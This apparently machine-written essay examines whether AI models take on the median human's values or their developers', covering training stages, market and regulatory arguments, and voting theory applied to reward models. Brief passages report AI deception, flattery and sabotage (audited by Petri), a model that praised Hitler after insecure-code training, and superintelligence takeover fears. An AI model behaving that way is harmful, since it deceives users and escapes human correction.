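# Whose values AI systems end up with: the median of humanity or the outlook of their developers

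## What the question asks and how a model acquires values

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT (from the company OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). People ask these chatbots moral and political questions, and the answers often lean toward a particular view. People disagree about why. A model trained on so much human writing might end up near the middle of human opinion, or it might take on the outlook of its developers or of some other group involved in its training.

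*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A reply that sets out both sides takes a position, though less obviously than a yes or no, because it depends on a choice of which two sides to include and how much space to give each. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested such replies on American participants across 20 disputed issues, including mass deportation. Each balanced reply gave a short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, was nearly equal: 0.68 on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 on the more liberal side. Even so, one participant who read a balanced reply about school vouchers objected that the issue did not have two sides.

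Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that even refusing to answer is not neutral, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. This is not very convincing for a single conversation, where a refusal influences hardly anyone, but it is more convincing for a policy of refusing. Somebody has to decide which topics a chatbot will decline, and if it will argue for open borders on request but not for closed ones, the policy favours one side. OpenAI seems to share the worry. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the company's rules for its models treat refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda.

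Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so some replies can be more partisan than others. But if every reply takes some position, it makes sense to ask whose position it is.

### What "values" means for a model

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) define values as what people find important in their lives, especially in ethics and morality, a definition they borrow from design research. A model has no life in that sense, so researchers look at its behaviour instead. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic by the stances it takes. They ask the model 50 questions on the topic, collect five answers to each, and have a second model estimate the probability that each answer supports, is neutral on or opposes the thing in question. They then average these estimates to get three numbers that add up to one. A model that scored 0.6,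 0.3 and 0.1 on immigration would mostly favour it.

A model's values show in its choices as well as its stated positions. Even when nobody has asked for its opinion, it chooses what to recommend, what to help with and what to decline. Gabriel and Ghazavi's account covers both statements and choices. They treat a quality such as compassion as a standing disposition, meaning a set of facts about what a system would do across many different circumstances. The account does not require inner experience, and they note that it is compatible with the view that machines have no minds. "Values" here therefore means stable tendencies in what a model states and chooses.

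Stability is a demanding requirement. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the framing around a question explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to the political compass, a questionnaire that places people on political axes. An answer that changes whenever the wording changes reveals little about a model's values, so researchers have to vary the wording and see what stays the same.

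### Where values can enter, and who decides

A company that builds a model starts by selecting text. Much of it comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The company's staff decide which languages, sites and kinds of writing to keep. Murray-Rust and colleagues find that the people who wrote the text can do little except opt out or sue over copyright. A community has more say if it controls the collection itself, as Te Hiku Media does with its Māori language models, whose licence keeps the text under Māori governance.

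The text available for training is skewed before anyone selects from it. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which social scientists call WEIRD, are over-represented in both research and online writing. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) puts the English share of OpenAI's training text at 93%. That figure describes an early generation of models, and companies now disclose less about their training data.

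The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict this text piece by piece. Nobody decides at this stage what the model should think about immigration. The model learns the patterns in the text, and *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that it also picks up whatever initial values the raw data imply. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage in almost any voice but does not yet behave like an assistant.

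In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the base model further on example conversations, which makes the model more likely to answer as the examples do. If the examples are noncommittal about politics, the model tends to become noncommittal too. Whoever writes or collects the examples therefore influences the model's answers, even if they have no view on the subject. WildChat, a widely used public collection, consists of real users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, so a company that trains on it passes on some of OpenAI's earlier decisions.

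The next stage is preference optimisation, which makes the model favour answers that did well in comparisons. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. It then adjusts the main model to earn high scores from the reward model without straying too far from where it started. Some newer methods drop the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The company designs the task, but the raters make the individual judgments, and they may live far from its offices. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Kenyan workers paid a dollar an hour.

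AI feedback can take the place of human raters. *Claude's Constitution*, an early account of Anthropic's method, describes having a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, and then having an AI model use those principles to choose the less harmful of two answers. For judgments about harm, this moves influence from the raters to the people who wrote the principles.

Companies now publish such principles in long documents called model specifications, which state how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification serves mainly as source material for the stages of training. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate example conversations and to rank responses. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of the current text of *Claude's Constitution*, with contributions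 from colleagues and, unusually, from several Claude models. OpenAI spreads the work more widely. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the result.

After training, a system prompt can still influence the model's behavior. This is a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the user usually cannot see. The AI company may write it, or a customer may do so if it has built a product on the model, such as a bank with a support chatbot. OpenAI gives priority to its own firm limits, then to the customer's instructions, then to the user's. Many of its rules are defaults that customers and users can override.

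The user adds the last layer through the wording of the question, the earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, stored memories of past conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new passage in the Model Spec on how the model should use this context to understand what a person wants. Two users can therefore ask the same model about immigration and get different answers, neither of which is quite "the model's view". Most research avoids this difficulty by studying the default answer, the one a model gives with as little prompting as possible.

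### The candidate answers

The most flattering possibility is that models end up with the values of the median human. The median answer to a question is the one with half the population on each side of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has compared language models to a "median human", although, as Benkler and colleagues report it, the comparison concerned what models can do and not what they value. (Whether a median even exists across many questions at once is a problem of its own.)

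A rival answer is that models take on the developer outlook, meaning the values of the people who own, manage or staff an AI company. This outlook is distinct from the rules the company publishes, since a libertarian engineer can write a cautious rule because the lawyers want one.

The third parties that influence a model's values include governments, as well as the writers of online text, raters and customers already mentioned. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues note that companies responded by tuning their models against tests of neutrality. One company's model can also influence another's when the second company trains on the first model's output.

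Finally, the values might belong to no human group. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as a composite, built in layers from the text, the raters, the specification, the customer and the conversation. A model could combine one group's social views with the caution of a corporate legal department and the politeness of a call centre, a mixture that perhaps no living person holds.

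"Developer" can mean three sorts of people. Owners control the company and can order a change. Staff choose the data and write the rules, as Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith did at Anthropic. Contractors, including most paid raters, do work that shapes the model but have little say in its design. These people may disagree with each other about immigration and many other issues. A model that resembled Kenyan raters would be bad evidence for the influence of Californian engineers, even though one company paid both. The developer outlook here therefore covers owners, managers and staff, and raters count as a third party. OpenAI's documents also use "developer" for outside businesses that build on its models, but "customer" is a clearer word for them.

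Influence on a model's values can also be intended or unintended. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, an article from January 2024, described Grok as explicitly designed to be an "anti-woke" alternative to other chatbots. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, meant to filter out harmful content, but Murray-Rust and colleagues recount that the filter also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts its own specification. Intended and unintended influence can be hard to separate, because staff may choose data or examples that seem ordinary to them, and what seems ordinary depends on their outlook. A developer's values can therefore reach a model without anyone having decided that they should.

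### Three tests

The possible answers lead to different predictions. If models matched the median human, their values would be closer to the public's than to their developers', and rival companies' models would roughly agree. If the values came from the people who write online text, rival models would also be similar, since they learn from much the same web, but they would lean towards the views of those who write most of it. If developers set the values, models should differ wherever their developers do.

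Researchers can test whether a model is closer to its developers than to the public by giving all three the same questionnaire and calculating a value alignment score, which measures how close the model's answers are to those of a person or group. A high score for developers would suggest, but not prove, that the model got its values from them. The staff of an American AI company and the writers of English web pages come largely from the same WEIRD societies, so a model could match the staff even if it learned all its values from the writers.

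A creator effect is a difference between models that matches a difference in their developers' own views or surroundings. Stray and colleagues found what looks like one. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama (Meta's model) won more approval from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side, with the widest gap for GPT, at 0.72 against 0.60. Grok scored 0.61 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the conservative side. That fits Grok's stated purpose, but Grok is only one model out of five, and its answers lean towards the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation, which evens out in the average. The evidence from Chinese models points against a creator effect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that they lean towards American values, and suggests that the available data and standard training methods are a more likely cause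 than any decision by the companies. Some of the lean may have come from training on the output of American models.

One comparison tests whether changing a developer's choice changes the model. The experimenter holds the base model fixed and varies one thing, such as the examples, the raters or the written rules. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on two different sets of examples. The models trained on WildChat became more neutral about immigration, while those trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises in following instructions, became more supportive of it. This kind of experiment can establish a cause, which the other two comparisons cannot, but it does not show the developer's motive. Alpaca was made to teach models to carry out tasks, yet it also shifted their stance on immigration. To trace such a shift to the developers' outlook, researchers would also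 need to know what the people who chose the data believed and whether those beliefs affected their choice.

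## Arguments about which forces will shape AI values

Researchers can put questions to today's models, but much of the disagreement about AI values concerns more powerful systems that nobody has built yet. People who argue about those systems have to reason from how companies, governments and minds usually behave.

### The case that developers decide

If one team builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the system does what the team intends, the team's intentions could affect everybody. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, quotes a version of this worry from Pablo Stafforini. Stafforini distinguishes the goals an AI ought to pursue from the goals humans actually have, and adds that the team behind the first AGI may not represent humanity's goals anyway.

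He thinks this should bother people with very different moral views. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness in the world as possible, and negative utilitarians care most about reducing suffering. Few people hold either view, so an AI that served humanity faithfully could still do badly by a utilitarian's standards. People with common moral views don't have that worry, but they have reason to worry about the team, whose members may be unusual or self-interested.

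The argument holds only if a team with odd values gets far enough ahead that customers, rivals and governments cannot make it change course.

### Barnett's reply

Barnett doubts that there will be a "first AGI" in any meaningful sense, because he expects AI systems to become more general and capable by increments. Companies will have to sell these systems along the way, and a company that ignores what its customers want usually loses them to competitors. Every company also has to obey the law. Barnett thinks both pressures had already shaped GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, and he sees no strong reason for them to stop as models improve. He concludes that customers and regulation will greatly influence AI values and that developers' own values will play a relatively minor part.

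Barnett suspects that many effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) imagine two stages. In the first, companies sell narrow AI and the market shapes its values. In the second, general AI arrives and takes its values almost entirely from whoever built it. Barnett would drop the second stage. If he is right, people who want to influence AI values should think less about the character of developers such as Sam Altman and more about market structure and law.

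Barnett concedes that training and running AI models brings large economies of scale, so a few companies may dominate and rivals may struggle to unseat them. He also accepts that a government could take over AI development and monopolise it, and that developers may grow very rich, which would give them political and social power well beyond their products. He thinks these possibilities justify some concern about developers' motives, but not the claim that those motives will be the main influence on AI values.

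A commenter called skluug accepted most of this but objected that states can regulate companies because they hold a monopoly on force, which whoever develops and deploys AI most effectively might upset. AI developers have the expertise and a head start. The objection mainly weakens the part of Barnett's argument about regulation, since a law constrains a company only while somebody can enforce it. It matters less if AI improves gradually and several companies continue to have similar capabilities, because governments then have time to react.

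### Whose preferences a market serves

Even if Barnett is right about competition, a customer's influence depends on how much they spend. If a bank spends as much on a chatbot as ten thousand subscribers do, the company has as much reason to please the bank as to please all of them, and the bank may mostly want a chatbot that never embarrasses it. People who can't pay, or whose language the product handles badly, have almost no influence. The market argument therefore predicts values that suit paying customers, which could be far from the median of humanity.

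Customers can also only reward what they notice. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that users do not choose a model's values and may absorb them unknowingly if they treat its answers as neutral information. But customers notice at once when a model's manner changes. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill recalls the complaints when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model. Many observers thought users missed the flattery, but MacAskill read through the complaints and concluded that people mostly missed something that behaved like a friend. On both explanations, the complaints were about the model's manner rather than its position on an issue such as immigration.

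Economic theory gives a more precise account of when competition helps. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user, Alice, who has to choose an action with incomplete information. Several AI providers have useful information, but each has its own preferences about what Alice does. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, much as a company does when it releases a model. In one version of the game, Alice then picks the one model that will serve her best.

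The result depends on whether a weighted mixture of the providers' preferences can reproduce Alice's. In symbols, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c ≈ u

where U₁ to Uₖ are the providers' utilities (numbers for how much each likes an outcome) and u is Alice's. If the two sides never differ by more than ε, Alice does almost as well in equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider, losing at most 2ε. An equilibrium here is a situation in which no provider can gain by changing its model alone.

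To prove this, suppose Alice did worse than that in equilibrium. Any provider could then win her over by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. Since none does, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one Alice would prefer. But Alice's preferences are roughly a weighted mixture of theirs, so she must also like the current outcome about as much as the alternative, which contradicts the assumption that she did worse.

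Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with drug companies whose models advise doctors. Each model gives weight to the patient's health but also favours its maker's drug. If the doctor always prescribes one of the drugs, averaging the models cancels these biases and leaves the doctor's own goal. If the doctor could also prescribe nothing, the guarantee would weaken, because every company prefers some drug to none and no mixture of the models removes that shared bias. The same would hold for politics. Most of the models that Stray and colleagues tested leaned liberal, and if every leading model leaned the same way on a question, the theorem would guarantee little to a user who leaned the other way.

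Collina and colleagues tested how well the condition holds in practice by comparing American opinion polls with nine language models' answers to the same questions. For each of 50 randomly chosen respondents per survey, they looked for the weighted mixture of models that best matched the person's answers. The best mixture consistently came closer than the best single model, and adding models generally helped. That is encouraging for competition, though a closer match can still be a poor one. The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that Alice can judge accurately which model serves her goals. A doctor can eventually check whether patients recover, but a person who asks for moral advice has no comparable test.

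*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, considers many users with different preferences. It compares providers that can tailor a model to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one. If providers can tailor their models and a condition similar to the earlier one holds, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. Without tailoring, the same condition allows equilibria in which users learn essentially nothing useful from the models. A provider may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, which also keeps that information from everyone else. In a test on polling data with demographic groups as the users, some groups were harder to match than others.

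These results change what the market argument predicts. Where competition works best, it gives each user a model that suits them, so a socialist and a libertarian would get different advice. AI values would then vary by customer instead of matching either the median human or the developers' outlook.

### How much room competition leaves

All this assumes there are enough competitors, and later work makes Barnett's concession about economies of scale look more serious. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) lists the pressures towards concentration: the rising fixed costs of pre-training, a shortage of good training data and intense competition for talent. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that an alternative product protects people only if they can also understand a decision, negotiate terms, switch providers or get a review. For example, an employee whose company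 has chosen one AI system can't simply use another.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that the creators of open models, which anyone can download and modify, still decide the models' values through the training data, the alignment process and the conditions of use. Few outsiders have the computing power to redo that work, but adjusting a finished model takes much less, so openness does reduce the creators' control.

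*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) challenges Barnett's conclusion most directly. It defines character as the stable dispositions that guide an AI in ethically significant situations. The paper begins with an opposing argument, similar to Barnett's, that competition and users' control over models would leave developers' choices with only a marginal effect. Competition may push companies towards a narrow range of helpful, perhaps flattering, models, or towards models that users can customise. Users can also override a model's character with instructions or further training.

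MacAskill and Davidson accept that these constraints are real but think they are loose. Companies with very different cultures succeed, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ in meaningful ways. This is good evidence that companies can succeed without giving their AIs the same character, although some of the differences may exist because companies are courting different customers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says an AI could respond to a person with an ethical dilemma by telling them to look into their heart, declining to advise, setting out the arguments others have made, or working through the considerations with them. He thinks these responses would sell about equally well but could lead people to different views. If so, someone at the company gets to choose between them, and he and his interviewer agree that only a few people at each company are primarily responsible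 for such choices.

Developers have even more discretion over how a model behaves in rare events. Hardly anyone picks a chatbot for how it would behave in a constitutional crisis or an attempted coup, so the market puts little pressure on that behaviour, even though it could matter more than everything else the model does. The market argument is therefore most convincing for everyday behaviour that customers notice and care about.

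Early choices can also shape later demand. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that people who grow up with AIs that refuse unethical requests may come to expect this, while people used to obedient AIs may resent refusals. Companies would then build AIs to match whichever expectation had become common. Barnett treats customers' preferences as a force acting on AI companies, but the companies' products may have helped form those preferences.

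*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this feedback. Let V stand for the user's values, M for the AI's and C for a fixed constitution written by the developer. The AI moves towards the user's values at a rate λ and towards the constitution at a rate w. Setting its overall rate of change to zero gives the point where it settles:

M = [λ / (λ + w)] V + [w / (λ + w)] C

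If λ is three times w, the AI's values end up three parts the user's and one part the constitution's. But the AI also influences the user, and because its values lie between the user's and the constitution's, it always pulls the user towards the constitution. With no other influences, the user's values would eventually reach C, however small w was. Real people are also influenced by friends, newspapers and churches, and the equations do not show how strong the AI's pull is in practice. They do show that a developer could have a small share in a model's values and still have a large effect over time.

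Regulation, the other half of Barnett's argument, also has limits. The European Union already has several relevant laws, including its data protection regulation, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* treats them as elements of a rights-based policy. These laws mostly cover how companies handle data, rivals and risks. They can rule out some behaviour and still leave a model's stance on most moral questions open. MacAskill and Davidson note that the public cares intensely about some things, such as child abuse material, and hardly at all about what AIs say on the foundations of ethics. Legislators have little reason to act where voters don't care. When a government does act, it answers at best to its own citizens, so regulation doesn't guarantee that AIs will have the median human's values either.

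### Values that match no human group

Barnett's argument depends on engineers being able to make AI systems pursue the aims they intend. Rinehart (2026), in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, is optimistic about this because competition to release models has also rewarded better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to draw out deception, flattery or sabotage. Such tools help a company find out whether a model does what the company wants, which is a separate question from whether the company wants the right things.

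Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that human kindness depends on accidents that AI training does not repeat. When someone drops a rock on their toe, an onlooker winces. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another and evolved to do so by using their own brains as templates for other people's. In this account, onlookers came to feel some of the pain they imagined, and empathy grew partly out of that. An AI has no humanlike brain to use as a template and has to learn about humans from scratch, so it can learn to predict their pain without wincing at it.

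Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the belief in souls equal before God played a real part in ending most slavery, and they are not confident that people would have reached the same conclusion without it. A different kind of mind, given the same history and arguments, might have reacted differently at every step, so they reject the idea that developers can raise an AI like a child. On their view, a powerful AI would probably have neither the public's values nor its developers', and the dispute between Stafforini and Barnett would matter much less. They have little patience with the question "aligned to whom?" because they think the hard part is stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone, an outcome almost nobody wants.

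The main reply is that AI systems learn from human data. Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, expects that even AIs that do not share human preferences will therefore largely share our social and moral concepts. He would grant such AIs some control of the future, much as people do with children who turn out to have different values.

A model can share a human concept without sharing the value, though, just as a con artist can understand honesty very well. The way models' traits seem to cluster is better support for Barnett. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill mentions experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it then began to praise Hitler and wish for the murder of humanity. He thinks the model had learned from its training text what sort of person does such things. He also says that models come out of pre-training averse to risk, as most humans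 are. Both findings suggest that pre-training gives a model recognisably human tendencies, including some very bad ones.

The evidence about current models doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument concerns far more capable systems that have also trained extensively on artificial problems. Questionnaires can't settle the dispute either, because a model that predicts human text well can give humanlike answers whatever it would do with real power. The evidence can show whose stated views current models resemble, but it only weakly supports any claim about a superintelligence.

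### What AI systems should value

Barnett and Stafforini predict where AI values will come from, which leaves open whether the outcome would be good. It is not obvious that AI should have the values of the median human. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that studying what people choose or believe is not enough to work out what an AI ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present.

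Gabriel wants AI to be built on principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and he considers three ways to find them. He prefers this to having developers look for the true moral theory and build that in, because he doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, reasonable people would still disagree about it, and an AI built on it would impose one group's values on everyone else.

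One approach Gabriel discusses is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons. His main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because they see a contract between citizen and state. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, mostly rule out actions and give an AI little guidance about what to do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found agreement on words such as "fairness" and "transparency" but not on what they require. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and too few came from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America.

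Another method borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People imagine choosing rules for AI without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel thinks they would choose safety and probably some human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off people in the world. This is plausible, but somebody has to decide what people behind the veil would choose, and Gabriel himself worked at DeepMind when he wrote the paper. His remaining method, combining people's actual views by voting or another procedure, gives everyone a say but is subject to the paradoxes of voting theory.

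MacAskill and Davidson propose a more pragmatic approach called compromise alignment. Developers would work out in advance which AI behaviour a broad coalition of powerful actors could accept, and would ideally let those actors verify that the models comply. This might prevent conflict between governments that fear each other's AI. It is less fair than what Gabriel wants, because the coalition consists of those with "hard power", which most people lack.

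Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed the best-known alternative to giving AI the values of either the median human or its developers. A superintelligent AI would act on the wishes humanity would have if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they hope to be. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred chooses A, but in an obvious sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. The AI would work out the volitions of all humans, including how they would change as people argued and learned together, and act where those volitions agreed.

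Yudkowsky's proposal would weigh the strength and clarity of people's preferences rather than simply count votes, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. The AI would also need stronger agreement to steer the world towards a specific future than to prevent something. In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about including these rules in the initial design. His larger aim was to leave room for moral growth. He asks what would happen if people a few years from now looked back on us as barbarians, and he wants the AI to detect that regret in advance.

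The danger is that an AI could do something everyone objects to and claim that wiser versions of them would approve. Yudkowsky saw the same danger with people in power, and said he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow someone's volition while that person protested. As safeguards, he proposes that the AI shut down safely if human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, and replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes are for something else. Gabriel's account requires principles that actual people can endorse, which is easier to check.

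Yudkowsky insists that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" whose votes should count the same as anyone else's. But they would have to write the first version of the procedure, including its definition of a volition, and he admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final results.

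## What a median of human values would be, and what training computes instead

The last of Gabriel's three methods, combining people's actual views by a vote, seems like the obvious way to give an AI the values of the median human. It works well for a single question whose answers can be ordered along a line.

### The median on one question

Suppose nine people say how many immigrants per thousand residents their country should admit each year, and their answers are 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The median is 5, since four people want fewer and four want more. The mean is 4 and the most common answer is 0. If the last person said 100 instead of 10, the mean would jump to 14 and the median would stay at 5. People can therefore move the mean towards their own view by exaggerating it, but they can't move the median this way.

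The median also wins votes, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 in what is now called the median voter theorem. The theorem covers an odd number of voters who decide by simple majority and have single-peaked preferences (Miller 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*). Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the line and, of two options on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. If the nine people vote between 5 and any higher number, a majority chooses 5: the person at 5 and the four below. The same happens with any lower number. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one in this way a Condorcet winner.

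Preferences aren't always single-peaked. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a risky drug dose fully, vaguely or not at all. A third of people prefer a full answer, then a vague one, then a refusal. Another third prefer a vague answer, then a refusal, then a full answer. The rest prefer a refusal, then a full answer, then a vague one, because they think vagueness is the most dangerous option. In head-to-head votes, a full answer beats a vague one, a vague one beats a refusal, and a refusal beats a full answer, each by two to one, so no option beats both of the others.

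*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, if their preferences can take any form. Opinions on most public questions are probably more orderly than that, so the result shows that cycles are a risk in general but is probably a poor guide to how often they occur on those questions.

### Which humans count

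A median also depends on whom it counts. Suppose 70% of people in a country of 100 million want chatbots to discuss assisted dying freely, and 20% do in each of two countries of 10 million. If each person counts once, 74 million out of 120 million are in favour, so the median answer is yes. If each country counts once, the answer is no, because most people in two of the three countries are against. Now suppose that 5 million people in each country use chatbots, and that their views split the same way as their country's. If only users count, 37% are in favour and the answer is no.

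Counting by person fits the phrase "median human" best. It would give India and China about a third of the total weight, far more than they have in English web text. Counting by country protects small nations but gives a citizen of Tuvalu vastly more weight than a citizen of India. A company that trains its AI on customer feedback counts by user, whether or not it meant to.

### Many questions at once

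Taking the median on each question separately can produce a set of views that nobody holds. Suppose a third of the population wants lower taxes and more public spending, and would borrow to pay for them. Another third wants lower taxes, less spending and no borrowing. The rest want higher taxes, more spending and no borrowing. Each group's budget is possible. But lower taxes, more spending and no borrowing each have the support of two thirds of people, so a chatbot that gave the median answer to each question would recommend an impossible budget.

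*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when people vote yes or no on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose out of the eight possible. It also describes a set of propositions in California on which no voter was on the winning side every time. This matters more when one answer limits the others, as in a budget. If the questions are largely unrelated, a combination that nobody chose can still be a decent compromise.

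Another idea is to look for one position that would beat every other in a majority vote. People's views can be drawn as points on a map, with economic questions running from west to east and social questions from south to north. Assuming that everyone prefers positions closer to their own, a theorem Charles Plott published in 1967 describes when such a winner exists. Plott allowed at most one voter to stand exactly at the winning point. All the others must pair off so that the two people in each pair want to move away from the point in exactly opposite directions. Otherwise, a majority can agree on some direction in which to move. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the theorem to populations so large that they form a continuous spread, and concludes that a winner would be rare there too.

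McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when no position beats every other by majority vote, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any position to almost any other. Whoever decides which options people vote on, and in what order, can therefore have great power over the result.

Miller thinks that descriptions of majority rule as chaotic may be exaggerated. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative to the mean voter's favourite position can win 64% of the vote, though one might still win a simple majority. Where those conditions hold, the mean has a better claim than the median to represent people across many issues at once.

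"The values of the median human" has a clear meaning only for one question and one population at a time. To apply it to a whole questionnaire, somebody has to choose how to summarize the answers and how much each question counts.

### What the reward model learns

Raters choose between answers instead of placing themselves on a scale, and most companies' methods turn those choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer y gets a reward r(y), and the formula predicts how often raters will choose y over another answer z:

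P(y over z) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))]

Two answers with the same reward should each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The formula treats disagreement as noise, as though all raters were judging the same quality and sometimes made mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters disagree because of traits that the reward model has no data on, such as income or politics. They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other answers.

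Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the best-fitting rewards rank answers by their average actual win rates. At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering one answer's reward can't improve the fit, which is true only if the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher reward always means a higher average predicted win rate, so it must also mean a higher average actual win rate.

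The Borda winner can differ from the median. Suppose raters compare three answers about immigration: cut it (A), keep it as it is (B) or raise it (C). Fifty-five percent of them rank A over B over C, and the other 45% rank B over C over A. These preferences are single-peaked, and A is the median position because it is the first choice of more than half the raters. A also wins both of its pairwise votes by 55% to 45%. If all pairs come up equally often, the win rates add up as follows.

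| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cut) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (keep) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C (raise) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these numbers gives a reward model that scores B about 0.53 above A, although most raters prefer A. In effect, the model predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when only 45% do.

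B wins because every rater prefers it to C. If raters never saw C, A would win by 55% to 45%, and A would still win if C made up less than a tenth of the answers in the comparisons. So an answer that nobody likes best can change which answer wins. A language model usually writes the answers that raters compare, and the company decides how to sample them, which gives the company some of the power that McKelvey found agenda-setters have. The company can use that power without intending to. Halpern and colleagues point out that models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and in this example extra paraphrases of C would help B.

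B is still a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, and many people would call that fair. Critics usually complain that it rewards blandness. That may partly explain why chatbots are so noncommittal about politics, although the companies' written rules could explain it just as well.

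Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, so A would win with 1.10. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive. It probably matters little with paid raters who don't know how the company will use their choices, but more if an organised group of users can send feedback.

A more common problem is that a choice between two answers doesn't show how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves the majority a little reading but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The company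 has counted only its customers, and it has also given their mild and strong preferences equal weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can fix the second problem from comparisons alone, since even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer is best on average.

### How far real training fits the theorem

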